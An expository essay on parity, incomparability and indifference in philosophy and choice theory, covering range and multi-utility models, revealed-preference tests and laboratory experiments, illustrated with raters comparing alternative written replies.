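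The lopsided case still gives Chang some support. Anyone who agrees that a much better working environment outweighs modestly higher pay has weighed the two, at least roughly. They may have no exact exchange rate, but they must reject some rates as unreasonable. This makes it harder to say that salary and environment cannot be weighed against each other. But the case does not show that two careers are comparable when some reasonable rates favor one and some favor the other.

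### What the relation is supposed to be

A successful chaining argument would show only that some fourth relation exists. In *Hard Choices*, Chang describes parity in terms of the difference in value between two options. If one option is better, the difference is greater than zero and favours that option. If they are equally good, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, the difference is greater than zero but favours neither. Her example is lemon sorbet and apple pie, which are both delicious but in very different ways. She suggests that options are on a par when they are in the same neighbourhood of value overall but very different in quality.

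In earlier work, Chang compared this kind of difference to the distance between London and Glasgow, which is 345 miles whichever way one travels. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, objects that distance is a property of the pair, so London does not have more of it than Glasgow. If the distance reflects something each city has, such as how far north it is, then one city has more of it and the difference has a direction. Carlson also considers whether parity might be a difference in the quality of value rather than the amount. But if two options have such different kinds of value that neither has more, less or the same amount, they sound incomparable. The account in *Hard Choices* combines quality and quantity, which helps, but it still relies on an intuitive grasp of "the same neighbourhood".

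Parity also differs from rough equality in the everyday sense, in which one reply may be slightly better than another, but by too little to matter. Derek Parfit used "roughly equal" for something closer to parity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagined a novelist and a poet competing for a prize, neither of them the worse candidate, and a second poet who is slightly better than the first but not better than the novelist. Chang reads Parfit as keeping the three familiar relations and allowing each to be precise or rough, whereas she adds a fourth.

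### Ranges of value

Several philosophers have tried to make parity precise. Joshua Gert represented an option's value as a range of numbers. One option is better than another if its whole range lies above the other's. If the ranges overlap, neither option is better and the two options are not equal.

Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, shows that this rule cannot be right. Any option is exactly as good as itself, but Gert's rule implies otherwise, because an option's range overlaps with itself. If A and B both range from 4 to 6, the rule also makes it impossible for a slightly improved option, A+, to be better than A but not better than B. To be better than A, A+ must have a range wholly above 6, which makes it better than B too.

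Under a few plausible assumptions, Chang proves that only one rule for ranges allows parity. Under this rule, one option is better than another if both ends of its range are at least as high as the other's and the ranges are not identical. Options with identical ranges are equally good. Two options are on a par if one range lies strictly inside the other, as 3 to 7 lies inside 2 to 8.

She thinks this rule probably fails too. Suppose apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par in taste. A mixture of apple and orange could be better than either alone without being better than pineapple, and each of the other two mixtures could likewise be better than its ingredients but not better than the third juice. Ranges cannot represent this, because the ranges of three juices on a par have to fit inside one another, such as 1 to 9 for apple, 2 to 8 for orange and 3 to 7 for pineapple. Any mixture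 that beats apple and pineapple must then have a top of at least 9 and a bottom of at least 3, so it also beats orange.

Chang concludes that if such cases are possible, no reasonable model based on ranges can represent parity. Range models of incomparability face the same problem, because incomparable options arguably allow the same pattern.

### A definition by betterness

Carlson defines parity without numbers, using only "better than". He calls option X "almost better" than Y if X is not better than Y, but either everything better than X is also better than Y or everything worse than Y is also worse than X. Two options are on a par if neither is better than the other and some third option is either better than one and almost better than the other, or worse than one and almost worse than the other.

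For example, someone could keep improving reply A until they reach the last version that is not better than reply B. If any further improvement would make that version better than B, then it is almost better than B. Because it is also better than A, A and B are on a par.

On this definition, parity always holds in both directions, and no option is on a par with itself. Parity is also not transitive, because A can be on a par with B, and B with A+, even though A+ is better than A.

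However, Carlson needs a stronger version of the chaining argument to show that every pair that fits the definition is comparable. Someone who rejects that argument can say some of these pairs are incomparable. Carlson claims only that the definition captures parity if parity exists.

### Permissible preferences

Rabinowicz, in *Value Relations*, also finds ranges unsuitable, but keeps Gert's idea that value depends on which preferences are permissible. A preference is permissible unless a person ought not to have it. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, develop the model mentioned earlier, in which one option is better than another if every permissible ranking puts it higher. Two options are equally good if every permissible ranking puts them level. On Rabinowicz's account, they are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one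 to the other.

Suppose reply A now scores 6 for thoroughness and 3 for kindness. A+ scores 6.5 and 3, and B scores 3 and 6. A reply's overall score is a weighted average of these two scores, and any weight on thoroughness from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible. At a weight of 0.4, for example, A scores 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.2.

| Weight on thoroughness | A | A+ | B | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 | B, A+, A |
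| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 4.5 | A+, then A and B level |
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 | A+, A, B |

A+ ranks above A at every permissible weight, so A+ is better than A. B ranks above both at a weight of 0.4 and below both at 0.6, so it is permissible to prefer B to either of them and permissible to prefer either of them to B. The correction therefore makes A better without making it better than B.

The example also shows how ranges lose information. A and B both score between 4.2 and 4.8, so under Chang's rule for ranges they would be equally good. A+ scores between 4.4 and 5.1, so it would be better than B. But A scores highest when thoroughness counts most and B when it counts least, and the ranges do not record which weight produced which score.

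Changing only the thoroughness of the blunt reply reproduces Chang's chain:

- If it scores below 5 for thoroughness, B is better at every permissible weight. This includes scores between 3 and 5, where the blunt reply is more thorough than B but not by enough to make up for its lack of kindness.
- If it scores between 5 and 7.5, the permissible weights disagree.
- If it scores above 7.5, it is better than B at every permissible weight.

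At exactly 7.5, the blunt reply scores the same as B at a weight of 0.4 and higher at every other permissible weight. The blunt reply is not better than B, but anything better than the blunt reply is also better than B. Carlson's definition requires a third option of this kind, so A and B are also on a par under his definition.

A tiny improvement at 5 moves the blunt reply from being worse than B into a zone where permissible weights rank the two replies differently. Chang would say the replies are now on a par, and a believer in incomparability would say they are no longer comparable. Both can accept every number in the example, so the model does not show which view is right. If it is vague which weights are permissible, the edges of the zone are blurred, as Elson suggested.

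Hájek and Rabinowicz also use the share of permissible rankings that favour one option to measure how close a pair is to an ordinary ranking. If every weight between 0.4 and 0.6 counts equally, A beats B in half of the rankings. A+ beats B at any weight above about 0.46, or in about 69% of the rankings. If A's thoroughness rose to 7, the share would be about 86%. Hájek and Rabinowicz call an option "almost better" when the share is close to 100%, though Carlson uses the phrase differently. In this model, A+ is definitely not better than B, because some permissible rankings put B first, so the share is not the probability that A+ is better.

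Rossi (2017), in *The Fitting-Attitude Analysis of Value Relations*, discusses an objection to Rabinowicz's account. If preferring A to B involves judging that A is better, the account permits that judgment even when the two are on a par and neither is better. One reply is that a person can prefer A without judging it better. A rater could then find A and B on a par and still permissibly prefer A.

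### How to choose

Chang thinks that parity matters because we can choose rationally only between options that we can compare. *Hard Choices* matches each relation with a response:

| How A and B compare | What a rational person does |
|---|---|
| One is better | Chooses the better one |
| Equally good | Picks either, for example by tossing a coin |
| Incomparable | Plumps for either, without any guidance from reason |
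| On a par | Commits to one, or drifts into one |

To commit is to put one's will behind a feature of an option. Someone choosing between careers in law and philosophy that are on a par can commit to the financial security of a legal career. On Chang's view, this gives her a new reason to become a lawyer, and she may then have most reason to do so. She may instead drift into law because it will please her parents, without putting her will behind that reason. Both are rational, but only committing creates a reason.

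Boot argues that none of this gives parity an advantage over incomparability as Joseph Raz understands it. In both cases, neither option is worse, so either choice is permissible, and neither is better, so reason does not determine which to choose. The options also differ in ways that matter, so a coin toss seems inappropriate, and the person has to decide by an act of will. Boot compares Chang's proposal to a new explanation of an untreatable disease, which does not make the disease curable. He worries most about collective decisions, such as a choice between economic growth and the environment, because a society often has no common will.

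Chang disagrees with Raz about what the will can do. Raz thinks that if a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear can make it rational to choose it. Chang replies that if the desire is relevant, it should have counted in the original comparison and would have made the pear better. If it is irrelevant, counting it changes the question. She thinks a commitment avoids this problem because it creates a reason that did not exist when the person compared the options. But it is hard to see why a person could not also create such a reason when the options are incomparable. Chang's answer depends on her view that reasons cannot guide a choice between incomparable options, and Raz does not accept that view.

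Chang also looks for a difference between parity and equality in sequences of choices. Suppose a job applicant can hold only one offer at a time. She gives up A+ for B, and later gives up B for A. Each swap seems permissible, but she ends up with A when she could have had A+. Chang says that if B is on a par with both A+ and A, choosing B over A+ makes it impermissible to choose A over B afterwards. If all the options were equally good, the applicant would need no such restriction, because no series of swaps could leave her worse off.

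This separates parity from equality, but not clearly from incomparability. Chang acknowledges that the same trap exists for incomparable options. She says that reason permits either choice when the options are on a par but gives no guidance when they are incomparable. Boot doubts that this distinction matters in practice, since in both cases the person does not know which option to choose and has to avoid trading down.

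The dispute is about whether a choice counts as guided by reason, which observers cannot tell from the choice itself. A person who commits to reply A and a person who picks it arbitrarily both take reply A. Their later behavior may not reveal the difference either, because Chang allows people to abandon a commitment at any moment.

We learn even less from a tie. Neither reply is better on either reading, so a careful rater may click "tie" in both cases, and may also do so when comparing A+ with B.

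Rabinowicz's model suggests one way that parity and incomparability could differ in the data. In the model, the relation between two options depends on which attitudes are permissible: preferring the first, preferring the second, being indifferent or having no preference. At least one must be permissible, which leaves 15 possible relations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. On the strictest reading of incomparability, having no preference is the only permissible attitude, so a rater who picks a winner makes a mistake. If the replies are on a par, one rater can pick A and another can pick B without either being mistaken. Parity could therefore appear as disagreement as well as ties. But raters also disagree when they are guessing or when they understand "helpful" differently, so disagreement would not identify parity either.

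## What choices can reveal: results from choice theory

A rater with no tie button has to pick reply A or reply B even if she cannot say which is better. If she picks B, she might prefer it, she might be indifferent and have clicked at random, or she might find the replies incomparable. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, points out that whatever an undecided person selects, she could also have selected with complete preferences.

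Collecting more picks doesn't necessarily reveal whether a person's preferences have gaps, meaning pairs of options the person can't compare. Economists who study "revealed preference" infer what people want from what they choose, and they usually take a pick to show that the option was at least as good as everything the person passed over. On that reading, according to *An algebraic approach to revealed preferences* (2021), completeness (having no gaps) adds nothing testable to transitivity. Any record of picks that fits a transitive preference with gaps also fits one without gaps.

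One way to tell indifference from preference is to change the options slightly. Leonard Savage suggested in 1954 that small sums of money could reveal indifference, and Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, turned the suggestion into a theorem. If the rater picked B but is indifferent, adding any bonus to A, however small, should make her switch, but if she prefers B, a small enough bonus should not.

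Danan's example shows why the theorem needs assumptions about a person's tastes. A shopper always takes the basket with more goods in total and, when the totals match, the basket with more of the first good. She may be indifferent between baskets with equal totals and use the first good only to settle ties. But her choices also fit a shopper who strictly prefers more of the first good when the totals match, and even one who is indifferent between all baskets. To single out the first description, Danan assumes that a strict preference survives small enough changes to the options and that every option has a slightly better one nearby. The theorem also assumes that a person never picks an option she likes strictly less, and that her tastes are complete.

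Without the last assumption, a rater who sticks with B after the bonus may prefer B, or she may have a gap in her preferences between the two replies and have chosen B arbitrarily. An observer who wants to allow for gaps has to compare her choices from several menus.

### Two options against a third

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed how choices can tell the two apart. They suppose that the observer knows every option the person would be willing to choose from each menu, not just the one she took. A rater could supply this information by ticking every reply she would accept.

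The classical test of consistency is the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, or WARP. Suppose a person would choose X from a menu that also contains Y, and would choose Y from another menu that also contains X. WARP requires that she also be willing to choose Y from the first menu. This makes sense if people choose only the best options, because X is then among the best in the first menu and her other choice shows that Y is at least as good as X.

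Eliaz and Ok assume only that when a person would choose an option, she considers nothing else on the menu better. They therefore replace WARP with the Weak Axiom of Revealed Non-Inferiority. Under this axiom, she must be willing to choose an option Y on a menu if, for *every* option X she would choose from that menu, she would choose Y from some menu that contains X. WARP requires this if the condition holds for even one such X.

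The two replies and the corrected version A+ show the difference. Here is what the rater would be willing to choose:

| Menu | If A and B are indifferent | If A and B are incomparable |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A or B | A or B |
| A, A+ | A+ | A+ |
| A+, B | A+ | A+ or B |
| A, A+, B | A+ | A+ or B |

The first row is the same in both columns, so comparing A with B does not distinguish the columns, but the third row does. If someone is indifferent between two options, any third option that is better than one must be better than the other, and likewise for worse. In the right-hand column, A+ beats A but not B, so the chooser is not indifferent between A and B.

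The right-hand column also violates WARP. The rater would choose B from the menu of three and would choose A from the menu of A and B, so WARP requires that she be willing to choose A from the three. She isn't, because A+ is there. The weaker axiom allows this because she never chooses A when A+ is available.

*Preordens regulares e indiferença comportamental* (Ribeiro, 2016), a master's thesis on this framework, states the theorem precisely. If someone's choices satisfy the weaker axiom, there is a transitive preference, possibly with gaps, such that she is willing to choose exactly those options that nothing on the menu beats. For a finite set of replies, the converse also holds. The axiom excludes some behaviour. Suppose A++ is A+ with a second mistake corrected. A rater who prefers A++ to A+ and A+ to A, but would accept either A++ or A when offered only those two, violates the axiom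 if she would accept only A++ when offered all three.

The theorem classifies ties by a convention. Ribeiro gives an example in which a person would take either of two options over a third. Her choices fit indifference between the first two and incomparability equally well. Eliaz and Ok require the preference to be "regular", which means that it treats two options as incomparable only if some third option compares differently with each of them. Ribeiro explains that this amounts to treating options as indifferent whenever transitivity allows it. So if the only other reply in the dataset is terrible, A and B count as indifferent by default.

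So a well-chosen third reply can show that a tie was not indifference, but no finite set of replies can prove that it was indifference. The evidence for indifference gets stronger as the differences between the third replies get smaller.

The theorem also does not explain why a person is undecided. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, mention that she may lack information about the options or about her own tastes, or the options may have many attributes that are hard to weigh together. "Indecisiveness" in this literature includes both uncertainty and incomparability, and parity would look the same in a person's choices.

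### Sequences of trades

In *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, Mandler (2009) holds that one-shot choices cannot distinguish indifference from incompleteness. This is compatible with Eliaz and Ok's result, although the two seem to conflict. If someone will take any option that nothing else beats, her choices depend only on her strict preferences, so relabelling an unranked pair from "incomparable" to "indifferent" changes none of them. Eliaz and Ok infer the label from the pattern of her strict preferences. Mandler does the same in *The Myth of the Indifference Curve* (2025), where he defines two options as indifferent when the same options are better than both and the same options are worse than both.

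Mandler also explains why the label matters to the person herself. A sequence of trades is harmful if it takes her from a better option to a worse one. Two options are indifferent exactly when swapping one for the other can never turn a harmless sequence into a harmful one.

The job applicant who gave up A+ for B and then B for A made a harmful sequence of choices of this kind. By Mandler's definition, she was not indifferent between B and either A or A+, because A+ is better than A, but B is neither better than A nor worse than A+.

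An observer can use this to test for indifference. If a person makes a series of trades between options she does not rank and ends up with something strictly better or worse than what she started with, she was not indifferent at every step. If this never happens, the observer learns less, because the person may have been indifferent throughout, or she may have remembered what she gave up and refused the last trade, as Chang recommends for options on a par.

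Classical theory treats indifference as rare, since the slightest improvement to one option destroys it, yet people often cannot rank two options. Mandler argues that if preferences can be incomplete, many pairs will be unranked and indifference will almost never occur. Exact indifference would then be an unlikely explanation for many ties between long, dissimilar replies. This is a theoretical prediction, though, and coarse judgment could also produce many ties.

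### Declining to choose

Eliaz and Ok's undecided rater always chooses something, but real people sometimes choose nothing. The economist Thomas Schelling once went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and bought neither, although he would happily have bought either if the shop had stocked only that one. *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral* (Gerasimou, 2016) models this behaviour with a person who chooses an option only if it is at least as good as every other option on the menu, and otherwise defers.

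Gerasimou proved that someone behaves like this, with a single transitive preference behind her choices, exactly when she meets four conditions:

1. She accepts any option that she is offered on its own.
2. Whenever she does choose, her choices satisfy WARP.
3. If she would choose X from a menu, she would also choose it from any smaller menu that still contains X.
4. If she would choose X from a menu containing Y, and would choose Y from a second menu, she would choose X from the two menus combined.

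In Gerasimou's model, indifference and indecision can be told apart even in a menu of two replies. An indifferent person will take either reply, while an undecided person will take neither and will never choose either from any menu that contains both. The model also differs from Eliaz and Ok's on the menu of A, A+ and B. In the incomparable case, Eliaz and Ok's rater takes A+ or B, while Gerasimou's rater defers because neither is at least as good as the other. Gerasimou's theorem recovers a unique preference without requiring regularity.

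This requires a strong assumption about why people decline. They may also decline because no option is good enough or because there are too many options, and Gerasimou models both cases separately. If a person would accept A alone and B alone but declines when offered both, she cannot be declining because the options are too poor. Overload is harder to exclude, but if she readily picks A+ over A, two replies of that length evidently don't overload her.

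Clicking "tie" differs from deferral in this sense because the rater gives up nothing, whereas Schelling went home without an encyclopedia. A visitor who leaves a rating site without voting is closer to deferring, but a bored visitor would do the same.

Danan's dissertation lets a person postpone her choice rather than decline it outright. He assumes that she is undecided if and only if she strictly prefers postponing to committing now. To check that the preference is strict, the observer adds a small bonus for committing now. An indifferent person takes the bonus, while an undecided person still waits. This assumption suits uncertainty best, since a rater who expects to learn what employers want has a reason to wait. A rater who believes that the replies are incomparable and will remain so has no such reason and may take the bonus.

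### Choices that vary

Observers rarely see every option a person would accept; they usually see single choices, such as B on Monday and A on Tuesday. Ok and Tserenjigmid adapted Eliaz and Ok's method to such data by treating an option as acceptable if the person picks it with any probability above zero.

They proved that her choices could come from indifference alone exactly when two conditions hold. First, if she sometimes picks X from a menu, she must sometimes pick it from every smaller version of that menu that still includes X. Second, if she sometimes picks X when offered only X and Y, she must sometimes pick X from any menu that contains both and from which she sometimes picks Y. To allow for indecision as well, they relaxed the second condition. It now requires her to sometimes pick X from a menu only if she sometimes picks X in a pairwise choice against each option she sometimes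 picks from that menu.

Suppose a rater picks B half the time against A and half the time against A+, but always picks A+ over A. Her choices can't come from indifference, because B would then have to be exactly as good as both A and A+. They fit a rater who knows that A+ is better than A and is undecided about B.

The method is weak because it ignores how often a person picks each option. Ok and Tserenjigmid give the example of someone who picks X over Y 99 times in 100. Her choices pass the test for indifference, although she more plausibly prefers X and occasionally slips. They therefore describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for indifference.

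The Bradley–Terry model of rating data gives every reply some chance of winning every comparison, so a rater who follows it passes the test for indifference between all replies, however far apart their utilities are. It is also hard to establish in practice that a rater "always" picks one reply. A rater who picks A+ over A in 20 trials out of 20 might still have a 14% chance of picking A each time, since such a rater would pick A+ in all 20 trials about once in every 20 sets.

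Choice frequencies give further information. If A+ beats A 80% of the time and B beats A 50% of the time, then under the Bradley–Terry model A+ has a utility about 1.39 higher than A's, and B has the same utility as A. A+ should therefore beat B 80% of the time. If it does so only 50% of the time, no single set of utilities fits all three frequencies under the model. But complete preferences could still produce frequencies close to these if some comparisons are noisier than others. A and A+ are nearly the same text, so a rater can easily spot the corrected mistake, while comparing A+ with the very different reply B may be much noisier.

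### One utility and a threshold

Theorists have two main mathematical pictures of a tie that is not an equality. The older one comes from Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*. He kept a single utility function but added a discrimination threshold, so that a person prefers one option to another only if its utility is higher by more than the threshold:

$$A \succ B \quad \text{if and only if} \quad u(A) > u(B) + \delta.$$

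The person reports a tie when neither option beats the other by more than a threshold δ. A preference of this kind is a *semiorder*.

*Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki 2010) quotes an example from Luce that is a more exact version of the coffee example described earlier. Someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. There are 401 cups, numbered 0 to 400. Cup 0 has one cube, and each later cup has a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. Suppose that utility falls by 1 with each cup and that the drinker ties any two cups whose utilities differ by no more than 25. She then ties cup 0 with cup 25 and cup 25 with cup 50, but she prefers cup 0 to cup 50. Her ties are not transitive, even though they come from an ordinary ranking by utility.

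A third option can reveal that ranking. She cannot taste any difference between cups 0 and 1, but she prefers cup 0 to cup 26, a difference of 26, and ties cup 1 with cup 26, a difference of 25. An observer can infer from these answers that cup 0 is slightly better for her than cup 1, though she could not have said so herself.

This is a problem for the criteria above. Cups 0 and 1 compare differently with cup 26, so Eliaz and Ok's definition classifies them as incomparable. The trade test does too, because the drinker would swap cup 0 for cup 1, cup 1 for cup 2 and so on up to cup 400, which she likes much less. But there is nothing incomparable about the cups. Both criteria detect that a tie was not exact indifference, and a limited palate is enough to cause that.

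With a threshold, a tie can also persist when one option improves slightly. Suppose the utilities of A, B and A+ are 5.0, 5.2 and 5.4, and the threshold is 0.3. The rater prefers A+ to A because they differ by 0.4. B differs from both by only 0.2, so she reports a tie between B and each of them.

Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved which preferences over a finite set of options have this form. Nothing may be better than itself, and two further conditions must hold:

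- If W is better than X, and Y is better than Z, then W is better than Z or Y is better than X.
- If W is better than X, and X is better than Y, then for any option Z, either W is better than Z or Z is better than Y.

These conditions look abstract, but they turn out to be what separates a threshold from the other picture.

### Several utilities at once

A multi-utility representation replaces the single utility function with a set of them. The person prefers one option to another only if every function in the set gives the first a higher utility. The rater in the earlier example, who accepts any weight on thoroughness from 0.4 to 0.6, can be represented this way, with one function for each weight. In that example, the tie with B remained after the correction.

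Aumann had already shown that, even without completeness, his remaining axioms guarantee a utility function that ranks one lottery above another whenever the person does. But this function also ranks the pairs that she leaves unranked, so it cannot show which pairs those are. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem by using a set of functions. Their theorem assumes that preferences are transitive and continuous, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never changes which one the person prefers. She then prefers one lottery to another when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set, and higher under some. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes sets of utility functions as the dominant tradition for representing incomplete preferences.

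In Truman Bewley's model, a person has one utility function but many probability distributions, and she prefers an option only if its expected utility is higher under all of them. Suppose reply A is worth 10 to the applicant if the employer welcomes detail and 2 if not, while B is worth 6 either way. If the rater can say only that the chance of the employer welcoming detail is between 0.3 and 0.7, A's expected worth lies between 4.4 and 7.6. That range includes values above and below 6, so she has no preference. Adding 0.2 to A in both cases moves the range to 4.6 to 7.8, and the tie remains.

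Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, distinguish these as indecisiveness in tastes and indecisiveness in beliefs. This distinction bears on the difference between incomparability and uncertainty. If the rater learns that the chance is 0.6, A is worth 6.8 and she prefers it, but she cannot learn how much she should care about kindness from any fact about employers.

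### Telling the two pictures apart

A tie can survive one small improvement under both pictures, so the test needs more options, such as an improved version of each reply. Let B+ be reply B with a kinder closing sentence, and suppose the rater prefers A+ to A and B+ to B. If she has a single utility and a threshold, A+ is more than δ above A, and B+ is more than δ above B. The lead of A+ over B and the lead of B+ over A therefore add up to more than 2δ. At least one of them must be bigger than δ, so she must prefer A+ to B or B+ to A. This is the first of the two conditions above.

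A rater with several utilities can tie A with B and still tie each with an improved version of the other. Suppose A scores 6 for thoroughness and 3 for kindness, as before, and B scores 3 and 6. The corrected versions are A+, which scores 6.5 for thoroughness, and B+, which scores 6.5 for kindness. With a weight of 0.4 on thoroughness, B+ beats A by 5.1 to 4.2, but with a weight of 0.6 it loses by 4.4 to 4.8. Because the order depends on the weight, B+ ties with A. A+ ties with B for the same reason, although each correction is an improvement at every weight.

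A researcher can also keep improving one reply. If the rater notices each correction, from A to A+ and from A+ to A++, then A++ is more than 2δ above A, and B can't be within δ of both. Under a fixed threshold, she can therefore tie B with at most two of the three versions. If A++ scores 7 for thoroughness, the rater with several weights ties B with all three, because B still leads A++ by 4.8 to 4.6 at a weight of 0.4.

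The test with two improved replies is more robust than the chain. It still works if each reply has its own threshold, perhaps because some replies are harder to assess than others. The chain fails in that case, since a B that is very hard to assess could tie with a long series of improvements.

Another clue is how the zone of ties widens. Suppose B scores 3 for thoroughness and is kinder than the blunt reply by some amount. The table below gives the thoroughness scores at which the blunt reply ties with B. The first rater accepts all weights from 0.4 to 0.6. The second always uses a weight of 0.5 and has a threshold of 0.25.

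| B's lead in kindness | Ties with several weights | Ties with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 only | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| 1 | 3.7 to 4.5 | 3.5 to 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.3 to 6 | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| 3 | 5 to 7.5 | 5.5 to 6.5 |

The second rater's zone is always one point wide. The first rater's zone grows in proportion to B's lead in kindness and disappears when the replies are equally kind, so the slightest difference in thoroughness then determines the choice. Ties between nearly identical replies therefore suggest a threshold, while a zone that widens as the replies become less alike suggests several utilities.

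Neither clue is conclusive. A person may both use several weights and fail to notice small differences. Her threshold for noticing a difference may also vary by pair, if unlike replies are harder to compare than similar ones. A threshold that varies this way can produce the same results as several utilities in all of these tests. Widening also does not distinguish a gap from uncertainty, since the range of weights may only reflect a rater's ignorance of the one true weight.

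The multi-utility model is much harder to refute than the threshold model. Any transitive pattern of strict preferences over a finite set of options can be represented by some set of utility functions, and a threshold produces such a pattern. A set of functions can therefore represent even the coffee drinker's preferences, but some of those functions must rank cup 1 above cup 0, which makes no sense for someone who dislikes sugar. Multiple utilities explain a rater's choices convincingly only if the functions stand for priorities the rater could plausibly have.

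The multi-utility and threshold accounts both fail if strict preferences are not transitive. The choices analysed in *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) show incomplete and intransitive preferences together. Models that allow for both are coherent in principle, but researchers have yet to develop and test one in the standard framework for risk.

All these tests are easiest for someone who can choose which comparisons to show. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (2025), by Ribeiro and Daniel Cajueiro, covers the case where the analyst must use whatever menus the data contain. If the preference may be incomplete, checking whether the choices fit one becomes computationally hard and may require infinitely many observations. Most rating datasets are of this kind, because they record votes on whichever pairs came up and seldom include a corrected version of a reply alongside the original.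 A developer who wanted to rule out a fixed threshold could commission the missing comparisons. For one pair of replies, the test needs only A, A+, B and B+.

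## Laboratory experiments on indecision

Experimenters can choose which comparisons to show and pay people according to their answers. A rater whose pay doesn't depend on her answers loses nothing by carelessly clicking "tie", but someone who says she would accept either of two bets may end up with the worse one. Economists have used this control over comparisons and payment to look for people who cannot rank two options. In most of their experiments, an undecided person can leave the choice to chance or put it off. People who know what they want sometimes have reasons to do the same, so interpreting each experiment requires an assumption about why people do it.

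### A button marked "indifferent"

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, gave people an option similar to "tie". Each participant picked a winning colour, red or black, and could win €15 by drawing a ball of that colour from one of two urns. Urn A held 100 red balls in the first decision, 95 red and 5 black in the second, and so on until the 21st decision, when it held 100 black balls. Urn B always held a total of 100 red and black balls, in a proportion that only an outside colleague knew. The participant could choose urn A, urn B or the statement "I am indifferent between the two urns", which let a random device pick an urn with equal chances.

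For someone betting on red, urn A gets slightly worse with each decision, so the series is a small-improvement test in reverse. Suppose she finds urn B exactly as good as a 50% chance of winning. She should be indifferent when urn A offers 50%, prefer urn A at 55%, and prefer urn B when urn A offers 45%. Under the main theories with complete preferences, including those that allow for a dislike of unknown odds, she should choose the statement at most once. About half of the participants chose it more than once.

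Many people clicked "indifferent" when they could not have been indifferent in the strict sense, so a button's label evidently does not determine what people mean by clicking it.

A discrimination threshold could produce the same result if people do not care about a difference of five balls. To check this, Cettolin and Riedl ran another experiment in which participants compared known odds with a sure payment. Hardly anyone claimed indifference more than once, so general carelessness about small differences does not explain the first result. The researchers also used 33 lotteries to measure how much each person treated different middling probabilities as alike. People did this to some extent, but not enough to account for the repeated ties.

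Hedging is harder to rule out. A person with complete preferences may dislike unknown odds, and being half as exposed to them may bother her less than half as much. Over a whole series of decisions, she may then prefer a coin toss between the urns to either urn, and choose it for that reason.

Cettolin and Riedl (2019) identified where people chose to mix the two urns, then measured how much those people would pay for the mix. According to *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025), this test assumes that someone with complete preferences who mixes repeatedly would pay something to do so. If she mixes over a range of decisions because she prefers the mix to either urn, she should be willing to pay for it. Someone who cannot rank the urns has no reason to think the mix is better, and may choose it only when it is free.

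A price of zero doesn't rule out a preference for the mix, because someone may like it too slightly to pay even a few cents. An undecided person may also pay to avoid making the decision, and this test would count her as a hedger.

### Betting on which shape is larger

Halevy and colleagues separated indecision from hedging without asking participants to pay. In each of 12 rounds, they showed 218 students at the University of Toronto two shapes and let them bet on which was larger. For each student, one randomly drawn answer determined whether they won 30 Canadian dollars.

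Each round had three questions. Two asked what a bet on the left shape and a bet on the right shape were worth, compared with a lottery that paid the same prize with a known chance. The student could answer with one chance of winning, such as 0.6, or a range. The computer then drew a lottery at random. She got the lottery if its chance of winning was above her range and the bet if it was below. If it fell inside the range, a coin toss decided. The other question asked her to bet on the left shape, bet on the right shape or mix the two bets. To mix, she filled an urn with 100 balls, some for left and some for right, and one ball drawn from it would determine her bet.

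Suppose a student has a definite belief about which shape is larger. If she thinks the left shape has a 70% chance of being larger, she values the left bet at 0.7 and the right bet at 0.3, so she bets on the left. She has no reason to mix unless she values both bets at 0.5.

A student who gives ranges and mixes might be undecided or hedging. An even mix of the two bets has a 50% chance of winning whichever shape is larger, which is attractive if she fears that either bet on its own might have only a 40% chance. Halevy and colleagues therefore worked out which combinations of answers are impossible for anyone who has complete preferences and likes hedging.

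Suppose she values each bet at 0.45 to 0.55 and mixes them evenly. The contradiction goes like this:

1. A lottery with a 55% chance is within her range for the left bet. She therefore accepted a coin toss between that lottery and the left bet, when she could have had the lottery itself. If her preferences are complete, the toss is at least as good for her as the lottery.
2. The same is true of a toss between the 55% lottery and the right bet.
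3. Someone who likes hedging does not mind mixing two good things. If each toss is at least as good as a 55% chance, an even mix of the two tosses is too.
4. The even mix gives her the 55% lottery half the time. Otherwise it gives her the left or the right bet with equal chances, which wins 50% of the time. Her overall chance is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.525.
5. She must therefore find a 52.5% chance of the prize at least as good as a 55% chance, and nobody who wants the money does.

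The first two steps rely on completeness. If she cannot rank the lottery against the left bet, she can accept a toss between them without judging the toss to be as good as the lottery, and the contradiction disappears.

The same reasoning gives a general condition on the upper ends of her two ranges, which we can call *u*<sub>L</sub> and *u*<sub>R</sub>:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{u_L + u_R}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\right) \ge \min(u_L, u_R).$$

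If the two upper ends are equal, this means that neither can be above 0.5.

Most of the violations came from a simpler conflict between the ranges and the direct choice between the bets. Suppose a student values the left bet at 0.55 to 0.75 but mixes the two bets evenly. Mixing gives her a known 50% chance of winning, which she has chosen over the left bet. If she finds it at least as good as the left bet, she should prefer any lottery with a chance above 50% to that bet, so the bottom of her range for the left bet should be no higher than 0.5.

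### What the students did

The students mixed the two bets in 62.8% of rounds. In 32% of those rounds, their answers fit indifference, because they valued both bets at exactly 0.5. Another 38% fit a taste for hedging, and the remaining 30% fit none of the complete preferences the researchers tested.

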